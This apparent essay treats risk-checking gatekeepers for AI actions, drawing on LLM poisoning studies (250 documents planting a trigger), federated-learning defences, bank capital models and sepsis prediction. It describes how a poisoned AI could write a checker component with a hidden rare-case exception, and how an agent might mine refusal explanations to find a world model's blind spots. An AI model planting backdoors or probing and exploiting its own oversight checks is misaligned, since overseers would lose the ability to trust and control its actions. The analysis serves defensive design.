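Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of gaining the right to update any given maintainer's model, independently of the others. With ten local models, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If each check uses only one local model, a breach affects about a tenth of the checks, and the expected share of corrupted checks is 2%, the same as with one central model. If every check needs correct answers from all ten, one breach can corrupt any check, so the federated arrangement is about nine times as likely as the central one to fail in a given year. A central body may also be able to afford better security than a small clinic.

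### How few documents can poison a language model

Anyone who trains a model on text from the public web lets strangers write part of its training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on this risk, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

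A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

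Limiting each contributor's share of the data would therefore give little protection. Even a 0.1% cap would allow about 600 times as much poisoned text as was needed to corrupt the largest models.

The study tested simple behaviours, and Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the planted behaviour would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product, although extra training on clean text gradually weakened it in one experiment. Later results are mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a planted behaviour survived further training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that further training on clean data switched off a behaviour planted during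 fine-tuning.

These results apply more directly to learned predictors, such as the SafePred guardrail, which uses a language model to predict an action's effects, than to audited world models. They do not show that 250 documents could corrupt an audited model. If engineers have written and checked the equations for a power grid, false web pages cannot change them. An attacker would need to get a false entry past the reviewers, and a version history would record who had approved it.

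They also matter for audited models that AI systems help to write, as in Dalrymple's plan. A poisoned AI system could write a component that is correct except under one rare condition. If that condition occurs in one case in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 1% chance of finding it. Someone who reads the component has a better chance, and a proof can cover every case. For example, if the verifier proves that the predicted load on a line never falls when someone connects a new consumer, the component cannot contain a hidden exception to that rule.

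Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the finished model. The defender's advantage is greatest when one maintainer holds all the data. In federated learning, the server's operator never sees the records and has to judge the updates instead.

### Five reports and one threshold

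Suppose a gatekeeper blocks any action with a risk above 0.05. It requests estimates from five organisations of the probability that opening a reservoir gate will flood a road. Four organisations answer 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03, and the fifth answers 0.40.

| Rule | Combined risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | Block |
| Median (the middle report) | 0.03 | Allow |
| Trimmed mean (the average without the highest and lowest reports) | 0.027 | Allow |
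| Highest report | 0.40 | Block |

The median and the trimmed mean are standard defences in federated learning, where the server usually applies them to each parameter separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), an influential analysis of both, starts from the fact that a single faulty machine can shift an ordinary average without limit. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a false report can do less damage here, but if the reports are averaged, any one party can still block any action. Even if the other four organisations put the risk at zero, a report above 0.25 raises the mean above 0.05. If the median is used instead, no party can block an action on its own.

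The fifth organisation may be a rival that wants to stop the project, or it may maintain the drains under the road and know that one is blocked. The five numbers are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only these numbers can distinguish them. Using the median prevents a rival from swaying the gatekeeper, but it also discounts a true warning about the drain. The gatekeeper then approves a dangerous action even though all five organisations reported honestly.

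The gatekeeper can still calculate how sure it must be before it ignores the warning. Let q be the probability that the fifth organisation is right. If it is wrong, the risk is about 0.025, the average of the other four reports. The overall risk is then:

0.40 × q + 0.025 × (1 − q)

This is above 0.05 whenever q is greater than 1/15, so the gatekeeper should block the action unless it is at least 93% sure that the warning is false. It can then ask for evidence, such as a photograph of the drain, and penalise parties that repeatedly raise false alarms. Investigating takes time, but a wrongful refusal may last only until an inspector has visited the road.

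### What tests of these defences have found

Federated learning has the same difficulty with unusual data. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *FedPCA* that a shared model makes large errors both for clients with rare data and for clients with wrong labels. Methods that help poorly served clients give more weight to both groups, and methods that exclude suspicious clients may exclude both.

Their remedy adds a second measurement of how clearly the model separates a client's examples into groups, without using the labels. If the model separates the examples well but disagrees with many of the labels, the labels are probably wrong. If it separates them poorly, the client probably has rare data. The method worked on three sets of images, but it was designed to find mislabelled data and might not detect a party that lies about a risk estimate.

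In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 defences against 15 kinds of attack. The table covers one of the study's two training methods and gives average accuracy at recognising handwritten digits while some clients tried to disrupt training.

| Method | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 71.2% | 47.0% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
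| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

The median helped a lot when clients had similar data but very little when their data differed, as it usually does among organisations that each know a different part of the world. FLTrust did much better because its server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction. The best federated defence in this comparison relied on a trusted central reference. In the tests, that reference dataset matched the clients' data. If a real one contained no blocked drains, the server might give little weight to updates from the only client that reported a blocked drain.

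*FUSE* (2026) also uses a small trusted dataset. It is designed for federated learning that deliberately enlarges updates from clients the model serves badly, so malicious updates cannot be identified by their size. The method rejected at most 9.7% of the honest updates from those clients, and its accuracy under the worst attack was 3.9 to 30.1 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. Protecting privacy can make the problem harder. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls for methods that can distinguish adversarial outliers from rare but genuine signals to which clients have added noise for privacy.

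Most tests use dozens of artificial members of equal size, but Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, used medical data divided among four hospitals, six regions or six skin clinics. Several well-known defences cannot work with so few members. Krum, for example, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five members to tolerate one attacker. With two attackers among four hospitals, none of the defences was valid.

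Weighting the parties by size also let one of them control the median. One skin clinic had 53.4% of the training images, so the weighted median was that clinic's update, and the other five had almost no influence even when everyone was honest. When the large clinic turned malicious, accuracy fell from 48.9% to about 12% under most attacks, which is close to random guessing. With equal weights, false updates lowered the median's accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points, and the loss of the clinic's honest data lowered it by another 7.5.

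Equal weights also had a drawback. With no attacker, the median was 5.3 points less accurate on the skin data than the ordinary average. It discounted whichever member was most unusual, which was the largest clinic in the skin data and the smallest hospital in the heart-disease data. A gentler defence, centred clipping, limits how far each update can pull the result, and it lowered accuracy on the skin data by only 0.2 points. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) argues that clipping can fail when data differ strongly and there are many outliers, and proposes a replacement.

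All of these rules have trouble with a moderate lie. *Fairis* (2026) points out that median-type defences rely on malicious updates being outliers, so manipulation within the normal range can pass. Suppose honest parties would report risks of 0.04, 0.04, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07. The median is 0.06, and the gatekeeper blocks the action. If one party reports 0.045 instead of 0.06, the median falls to 0.045 and the action passes, though no report looks unusual. In one of Malkani's tests on the heart-disease data, false updates within the normal spread lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points when updates were combined using the median, and by 0.3 points when they were combined using the ordinary average.

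### Does a growing network filter out bad models?

*Gaia Network* argues that growth will protect its network of local models from contamination. It reasons that if agents can filter out or ignore most contamination, observations will gradually correct the remaining errors and make the shared model more accurate. That accuracy, in turn, makes contamination easier to detect. Because the network never deletes earlier knowledge, a bad model adds noise without replacing anything, and agents can later reduce its weight and recalculate. The paper compares this to an immune system that becomes stronger as it encounters more threats, and to the way open-source software improves.

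Independent mistakes partly cancel out as a network grows, but deliberate contamination may push every estimate in the same direction. More contaminated reports then increase the network's confidence in the wrong answer.

False identities make this easy in an open network. Suppose five honest parties each put a risk at 0.10, so a gatekeeper with a limit of 0.05 blocks the action. If someone who wants approval invents six more parties that all report zero, the mean falls to 0.045 and the median to zero. Most defences in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues assume that most clients are honest, but one person can break that assumption if the network lets them create any number of clients.

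The FoolsGold defence gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, because one attacker's false clients tend to behave alike. It was unreliable in the benchmark. When clients had different data, the model's accuracy on handwritten digits was 81.1% with one training method and 41.5% with the other. Honest clients can also resemble each other because they have seen the same danger. Verifying members' identities, as regulators do for hospitals and grid operators, is more dependable. Members' claims about themselves also need verification, since Malkani notes that a hospital could increase its weight in the model by exaggerating its number of patients.

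Checking identities does not prevent collusion between real organisations. Five real developers may profit from a low estimate of flood risk, and each can cite the others as confirmation. Gaia's trust models would rate each source by its identity and past behaviour, but a developer can build a good record with honest forecasts of ordinary rainfall and lie only about the flood. Gaia's designers also believe their network can satisfy six principles that the researcher Eric Drexler proposed for preventing collusion among AI systems, though they say these principles still need formal validation.

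The argument also assumes that reality tests models "with as little delay" as possible. For rare disasters, the delay can last decades. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 1% a year, and a dishonest model puts it at 0.1%. The probability of 30 years without a flood is 74% under the accurate model and 97% under the dishonest one. If the two start with equal weight, Bayesian updating after 30 years without a flood raises the dishonest model's weight to 57%. A flood in the next year would cut it to about 12%, but by then the gatekeeper may have approved building a town on the flood plain.

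A large network can shorten the delay by comparing similar places. A thousand such rivers would have about ten floods a year under the accurate model and one under the dishonest model, so a single year of data would usually be enough to tell which model is accurate. This is an advantage of sharing evidence, and a central maintainer could use the same data. Comparing rivers doesn't help if the river in question is unlike the others, or if the attacker lies about only one river.

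Keeping old models lets the network restore a correct estimate, but it cannot reverse an action that a gatekeeper has already approved. A gatekeeper could therefore quarantine each new model, letting it add warnings immediately but not lower a risk estimate until people had checked the model. Attackers could then abuse warnings to block useful actions, so parties would still need to support their warnings with evidence.

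### When the AI under check searches for errors

An AI system searching for a plan that passes the check tends to find the world model's mistakes, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. Suppose a world model wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000. The table gives the chance that at least one harmful plan gets through, assuming the AI tries unrelated plans. In the last two columns, three models must all approve a plan. The last column also assumes that one harmful plan in 10,000 falls into a coverage gap that all three share.

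| Harmful plans tried | One model | Three models with independent errors | Three models with a common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.00001% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.0001% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.001% | 63% |

Using several models greatly reduces the risk if their errors are independent. If they share a gap, using several only delays the failure, since 10,000 attempts against all three succeed as often as 1,000 against one. Language models often share errors, so an operator cannot assume the independence on which the middle column depends.

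The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the number of models. An AI system that learns from each refusal may need fewer attempts than the table suggests. SafePred explains its refusals so that the agent can find a safer plan, but the agent could also use those explanations to search for the model's weaknesses. A gatekeeper could limit retries and ask a human to review any plan that passes after many refusals.

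Rival models can make exploitation easier if the AI needs approval from only one. If 20 independent models each wrongly approve one harmful plan in 1,000, about 2% of harmful plans would get approval from at least one. Someone other than the AI has to choose, before seeing the plan, which models count.

The danger increases when the AI being checked helps write the model. It could introduce an error by mistake and later benefit from it, or leave out a harm on purpose. Tests written by the same AI may not reveal either problem because, as Zhu and Cai point out, generated tests can share the agent's mistaken assumptions. They add that an AI critic given the same misleading context as the agent is not an external verifier.

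A safer arrangement would bar an AI system from editing or testing any model used to check that system's actions. The other models should differ in their data and methods as well as their owners. The gatekeeper should also take measurements, such as the reservoir's current water level, from instruments that the AI cannot alter. If a false reading reaches all the models, they can all give the same wrong answer, even if their maintainers built them independently.

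## Bank capital rules, where the firm being checked supplies the model

An AI system should have no influence over the model that checks it, but bank regulators allow banks to supply the models used to check them. A bank must fund part of its lending with *capital*, which is its shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses without failing. Riskier loans require more capital. Since 2007, banks have been able to estimate this risk with supervisor-approved models of their own, which provides almost two decades of evidence on local models under central supervision.

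### Two ways to measure the same loan

The rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose agreements governments write into law. A bank multiplies each loan by a *risk weight* and adds up the results to get its *risk-weighted assets*. It must hold capital worth at least a set share of that total, which is 8% in the examples here.

Under the *standardised approach*, regulators set the weights. A typical company loan has a weight of 100%, so a loan of €100 million requires €8 million of capital. Under the *internal ratings-based approach*, the bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much it would lose in a default. The Basel Committee's formula then turns the bank's estimates into a weight.

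The table applies the 2007 formula to a €100 million company loan, using the Committee's standard values for the other inputs (a 45% loss after a default and a maturity of two and a half years).

| Reported chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | €2.4m |
| 0.5% | 70% | €5.6m |
| 1% | 92% | €7.4m |
| 2% | 115% | €9.2m |

A bank that reports a risk of 0.5% for a borrower whose true risk is 1% saves €1.8 million of capital, which it can use to support other loans. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue let banks borrow cheaply even when they take large risks, so they usually prefer borrowed money to capital. If a bank fails, the public may bear some of the loss.

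Regulators accepted this conflict of interest because banks know their borrowers. Arnal and Lannoo (2026) explain in *Do Not Blame Basel*, a paper for the think tank CEPS, that a sophisticated bank may measure risk more precisely than a simple rule can, and that letting it use its own models encourages it to maintain good ones. Supervisors also imposed conditions. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years before approval, and validate it every year afterward. But many banks had more than a hundred models with thousands of parameters, which made thorough supervision difficult.

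### What German banks reported

The best evidence on how banks used this freedom comes from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021). The paper uses Germany's register of large loans, which covers exposures of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted internal models, and these banks held about half of the loans.

Banks moved to the new approach one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. During the transition, a bank reported a chance of default for loans in portfolios that had moved and in those that had not, but its estimates affected the capital requirement only for the first group. Two banks might also lend to the same company, one from a portfolio that had moved and the other from a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both had to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the first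 could reduce its capital requirement by reporting a low number.

For the same company in the same year, default estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the capital requirement. For a typical borrower, that reduces the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The estimates were also lower than actual default rates. Behn and colleagues calculated that using the actual rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. An earlier version of their study found a gap of 0.5 to 1 percentage point between the estimates and actual default rates.

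Honest mistakes alone do not explain the pattern of low estimates well. Banks charged higher interest on loans whose risk they assessed with internal models, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. The shortfall was largest where a low estimate reduced required capital the most, such as on loans to apparently safe companies, where the formula's capital requirement rises fastest with estimated risk. Banks short of capital reported lower estimates than other banks for the same company. The gap between required capital and actual losses was also wider under the advanced approach, where banks estimate more of the inputs.

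Supervisors had approved the models that produced the biased estimates. Estimates for loans whose models were still awaiting approval did not have the same bias, even though banks had to start the approval process with models that performed well.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, the bank's estimate did not change significantly. Underestimation was worst in new lending. Estimates fell further short of actual default rates for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, loan officers might stop recording doubts about a company's management, and a supervisor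 could hardly prove that they had any.

These results come from company loans in one country up to 2012, although the researchers cite three other studies that confirm them in different settings. More recent European data are more reassuring. The European Banking Authority, EBA (2026), found that banks' estimates at the end of 2024 were on average higher than the default rates of the previous ten years. But those ten years did not include a crisis like that of 2008, and supervisors still judged about 10% to 13% of estimates in several portfolios too low without good reason. They rarely judged more than 5% unjustifiably high.

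### Giving every bank the same portfolio

A supervisor who sees two banks with different risk weights cannot immediately tell whether their models or their customers differ. One Basel Committee study found average weights for home loans ranging from 5% at some banks to 80% at others, and some of that difference reflected real differences in risk. Supervisors therefore also ask banks to model identical hypothetical portfolios.

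In a 2013 exercise that Arnal and Lannoo describe, 32 international banks assessed the same loans to governments, banks and companies. The Committee then calculated how each bank's estimates would affect a capital ratio of 10%. For 22 banks the ratio would change by less than one percentage point, but for the outliers it could rise or fall by as much as two points.

The EU repeats such an exercise every year for trading portfolios. EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks and 105 financial instruments. It measures the spread of their answers as:

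spread = (Q3 − Q1) / (Q3 + Q1)

A quarter of the banks report less than Q1 and a quarter report more than Q3. If Q1 is €86 million and Q3 is €114 million, the spread is 14%. The EBA's companion report gives the spread when banks apply the main part of the new standard formula.

| What the banks calculated | Spread in 2022 | Spread in 2025 | Q3 divided by Q1 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Value at risk*, a loss the portfolio should rarely exceed | 21% | 14% | 1.3 |
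| The same measure for a period of market stress | 28% | 27% | 1.7 |
| Losses from defaults and downgrades | 45% | 43% | 2.5 |
| Standard formula | 16% | 8% | 1.2 |

For the same portfolio, a bank at the upper quartile reports about two and a half times as much risk from defaults and downgrades as a bank at the lower quartile. An approximate measure of the resulting capital requirement has a spread of about 21%. Part of the disagreement comes from choices the rules permit. For example, each bank selects its own period of market stress, and banks that selected the same period report more similar results.

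This method identifies outliers with little effort and gives national supervisors a list of them to investigate. But it measures how closely banks agree rather than how accurate they are, so the spread could be zero even if every bank ignored the same danger. A bank also knows which portfolios belong to the exercise, and smaller banks may rarely trade anything like them.

Supervisors find more problems when they inspect models more closely. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed banks' internal models in its largest supervisory project to date. It made over 5,000 findings and increased risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it reviewed. Banks were supposed to finish most of the repairs by January 2022, but some will have taken until 2026. Estimates of company defaults have also converged. According to the EBA, the interval containing almost all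 banks' average estimates narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025.

### The output floor

The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms kept internal models but limited how much capital they can save. Under the *output floor*, a bank's total is:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (internal figure) and (72.5% × standard figure)

If a bank's internal figure is 50 and the standard figure is 100, the bank must use 72.5. If its internal figure is 80 instead, it can use 80.

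The floor means a bank gains nothing by reporting less than 72.5, but the second bank could still gain by lowering its figure from 80 to 72.5. The floor also applies only to the bank's total, so a bank can use a very low estimate for one portfolio if its estimate for another is high enough. Suppose a bank has two portfolios, each with a standard figure of 100, and its models give 40 for one and 110 for the other. The total of 150 is above the floor of 145, so the bank can use the estimate of 40.

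The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025. It is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030, although temporary reliefs for some loans last until 2032 and could continue until 2036. In 2026, the bank with figures of 50 and 100 would therefore have to use only 55.

European regulators disagree about what to do next. The European Commission asked in 2026 whether to make the reliefs permanent or change the percentage. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) reports that permanent relief would give banks the largest reduction by 2033. France's bank regulator wants permanent changes, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). The French regulator's deputy head argues that repairs to the models have already dealt with the variation between banks (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator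 calls for output floor reforms*). Arnal and Lannoo reply that material variation survived even intensive supervision. The benchmarking results give each side some support, since default estimates have converged but the unjustified errors are still mostly on the low side.

The UK has no floor in force in 2026. Its final rules, which the accounting firm Forvis Mazars dates to January 2026 in *Basel III*, take effect in January 2027. In *Prudential regulation in 2026*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects the full floor in 2030, as in the EU.

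American negotiators insisted on a floor in 2017, according to *Europe's next chore*, but the proposal US regulators published in March 2026 has no general floor. It would instead stop the largest banks from using most internal models, leaving little for a floor to limit. The main exception is trading, where banks could still use approved models. Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reports that there would be no floor there either. The rules are not yet final. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

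### When the standard formula is wrong

Regulators allowed internal models because the earlier standard rules worked badly. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad groups with fixed weights. A loan to a company with a 0.1% chance of default could require the same capital as a loan of the same size to a company with a 5% chance. The riskier company would pay more interest, so the rule encouraged banks to lend to it. An output floor can have a similar effect on a bank whose internal figure is below the floor, because replacing safe loans with riskier ones in the same group may not increase its capital requirement.

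Banks can also manipulate a standard formula by misdescribing what they own. In one of the EBA's test portfolios, changing an instrument's underlying asset substantially altered the capital requirement. In another, a bank could calculate every sensitivity correctly and still get a very different result by putting the instrument in a doubtful category. Supervisors have to check these descriptions as well as the arithmetic, though a wrong category is easier to prove than a slightly optimistic estimate.

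A more serious danger is that one formula can push every bank towards the same mistake. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and divided the securities into layers, the safest of which often received the top credit rating. From 2002, American rules gave the most highly rated layers a risk weight of 20%, compared with 50% for an ordinary home loan. Holding $100 million of home loans required $4 million of capital, but the same amount of top-rated securities required only $1.6 million. This gave banks a reason to buy the securities, and many suffered losses together when house prices fell. Behn and colleagues cite the economist Viral Acharya's argument that the low weights helped make these securities a danger to the whole financial system.

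The regulators' rule was uniform, but the weight depended on ratings from private agencies. The securities' issuers paid these agencies, which gave the agencies a commercial interest in favourable ratings. The episode is therefore not simply a failure of central models. A more cautious weight would have reduced the damage, but to set one, regulators would have had to recognise the danger that the ratings missed.

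### If AI companies supplied the model

An AI company would often be the best-informed maintainer of a world model for checking its own system, because it knows how the system behaves. A hospital using the system knows its own wards. But both would benefit if the model predicted less harm, because the gatekeeper would then approve more actions. The German evidence suggests that approving such a model once, or even validating it every year, would not be enough.

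Supervisors could copy the comparison that exposed the bias by asking several companies, including some with nothing to gain from approval, to estimate the risk of the same action. They could also look for decisions that reveal what a company believes, as interest rates did for banks. If a developer's model rates an agent as safe for a customer's payment system but the developer does not let the agent use its own, the supervisor should ask why. A shared set of test actions would help supervisors find outliers, as long as companies could not tune their models to it.

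A gatekeeper could also have a floor. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a 1% risk of a power cut. The developer's model predicts 0.2%, and a crude public model predicts 2%. With a floor of 72.5% of the public model's estimate, the gatekeeper would use 1.45% and block the action. The floor should apply to each type of harm separately, so that caution about minor faults cannot offset an optimistic estimate of a disaster. The 72.5% figure has no special meaning for AI, so someone would have to choose a percentage by testing how often the public model overestimates the risk.

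This arrangement needs a central model as well as local ones. Banking regulators could base a standard formula on decades of loan records, but no comparable records exist for most actions of AI agents. If the public model omits a harm, it estimates that harm at zero, so the floor is also zero.

Supervisors can also check banks' estimates of frequent events, such as defaults, against what actually happens. If a bank has 10,000 borrowers with a true default rate of 0.5%, about 50 will default in a year. A bank that understates the rate by a quarter predicts about 37, and several years of records would normally reveal the difference. An AI system's record would help much less with rare disasters, because an understated risk can go unnoticed for decades, as with the dishonest flood model.

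Errors also have different consequences. A bank that understates its risk by a quarter has less capital to absorb losses but may still survive. A gatekeeper gives a yes-or-no answer, so slightly underestimating the risk can get a harmful action approved, and if the harm is irreversible, no reserve can undo it. If AI companies had to hold money against damage, that money could compensate victims of smaller accidents and give the companies a reason to estimate risk honestly, but it could not replace the check.

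Finally, banks took months or years to shift their lending towards loans whose risk their models understated. An AI agent searching for a plan that passes the check could find a similar weakness within a single task, long before an annual validation.

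## What central models miss and local knowledge supplies

Regulators let banks use their own risk models partly because banks know their borrowers. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a general argument for relying on local knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central economic planning. His argument also applies to a central world model, because the model's maintainer, like an economic planner, depends on facts that other people hold.

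### Hayek's argument

Hayek accepts that if one mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. He thinks no planner can have all those facts, for four reasons.

1. The relevant facts are scattered among many people. Each person has only a few of them, and one person's information often contradicts another's.
2. Many of these facts concern a particular time and place. Hayek grants that a panel of experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but a shipper who fills half-empty cargo steamers has to know which ones have room now.
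3. The facts keep changing. A factory stays open because someone finds another supplier when the usual one fails to deliver.
4. People cannot report such facts as statistics. To produce a total, they have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

He concludes that decisions that turn on such facts should rest with the "man on the spot".

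A gatekeeper that relies on aggregate statistics could easily miss a local fact that makes an action dangerous. Suppose a health ministry's model records that 95% of hospital backup generators work, and an AI system proposes cutting the mains supply to one ward for an hour. From the model, the gatekeeper would calculate a 5% chance of leaving the ward without power. But the hospital's engineer took that ward's generator apart this morning and knows the ward would lose power.

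Hayek adds that people on the spot need information from elsewhere, and he thinks prices supply it. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce. Europe's grid coordination centres publish limits for critical power lines, which work in a similar way because traders can use them without seeing the grid model.

However, prices often leave out harm to third parties. A farm that pumps groundwater pays for the electricity but not for the town wells it dries up, so it can't learn of that harm from its costs. Hayek was explaining how an economy uses its resources well, and his argument does not show that local decisions are safe for everyone else.

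### Scott on simplification

In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott examines what governments lose when they simplify a society to manage it. One of his main examples is the scientific forestry that began in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials measured a forest by its timber yield, which left out the plants that villagers used for food, medicine and animal feed, and much of the life in the soil. Foresters then replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first crop grew well, but later ones did worse, partly because the foresters had removed things that kept the trees healthy.

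Scott calls the simplification *legibility*. It tends to destroy what he calls *metis*, the practical knowledge that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down in a manual. He does not claim that every simplification ends badly, and he acknowledges that state public health campaigns have done lasting good. According to Psych Safety's summary of his argument, besides simplification, the great disasters required an uncritical faith in redesigning society from first principles, an authoritarian state, and a population too weak to resist.

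He also tried to distance himself from Hayek, according to the introduction to *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State*, and he did not advocate unregulated markets. He warns that officials may change the world to fit their model, a danger that Hayek does not emphasise. A gatekeeper could encourage similar changes. If its model covers only standard hospital wards, AI systems will get more approvals in those wards, and hospitals will have a reason to convert the others. The model's measured accuracy would then improve, even if the conversions removed something that nurses relied on.

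### Limits of local knowledge

When Hayek wrote, planners mostly had to work with totals. Today a database can hold every electricity meter's readings separately and update them within seconds, which weakens his point about statistics. A central gatekeeper can also leave most facts with their owners and request only those it needs to check a particular action, as in the proposal for signed attestations. But sensors record only what someone chose to measure. If nurses on one ward routinely silence an alarm because it goes off too often, the equipment log may record only that the alarm works. The gatekeeper could ask the nurses, but only if someone had realised that this was worth asking about.

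Local knowledge can also be wrong. A farmer who has used the same well for thirty years may not know that the water table is falling. Others may know the truth but have a reason to hide it. The German banks' default estimates show how strongly an incentive can affect a report.

Even local models that are accurate and honestly reported can miss a harm that crosses a boundary. Before the 2003 blackout, for example, a grid coordinator's model lacked the status of a line in its neighbour's area. Small effects can also add up, as with the two companies' loads on a shared power line. If fifty builders upstream of a town each pave a field and raise the town's flood level by 1 centimetre, each can correctly report that its own project is harmless, but together they raise the water by 50 centimetres, which is enough to top a flood wall with 30 centimetres to spare.

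### One sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a formula with a fixed weight for each input.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk and was also used in the HIV study, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

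Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but only 843 of these involved sepsis. It therefore caught 33% of the cases, whereas random alerts at the same rate would have caught about 18%. Only 183 of the patients it identified had not already received timely antibiotics.

Part of the difference from Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition less meaningful to hospitals and patients. The lower score therefore doesn't measure only the effect of moving a model to a new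 hospital.

The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the patient's score. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model was no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests. Some of its apparent accuracy had come from clinicians' existing suspicions. Similarly, if a gatekeeper's model relies on signs that human experts are worried, it may perform well in trials and then fail once an AI agent has taken over the experts' work.

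Accuracy also varied between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Outside tests of the first version have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

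Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites.

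| Health system | AUC of second version | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A common alert threshold would have worked badly. At a score of 29, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while Emory would have caught more than 60% but with more false alarms.

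These results suggest that local adjustment matters, but they don't show how much of the improvement it produced. Epic also changed the type of model and dealt with earlier problems in its method, and the study did not compare the second version with an untrained copy. A single model can sometimes work well outside the health system it came from. A Duke Health model had an AUC of 0.906 to 0.960 when Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it in another health system's emergency departments.

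Local training also leaves some gaps. Epic advises against relying on the second version's scores in the first hour of a patient's care unless blood count results are available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that period without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. The model's coverage therefore depends partly on how quickly a hospital's laboratory works.

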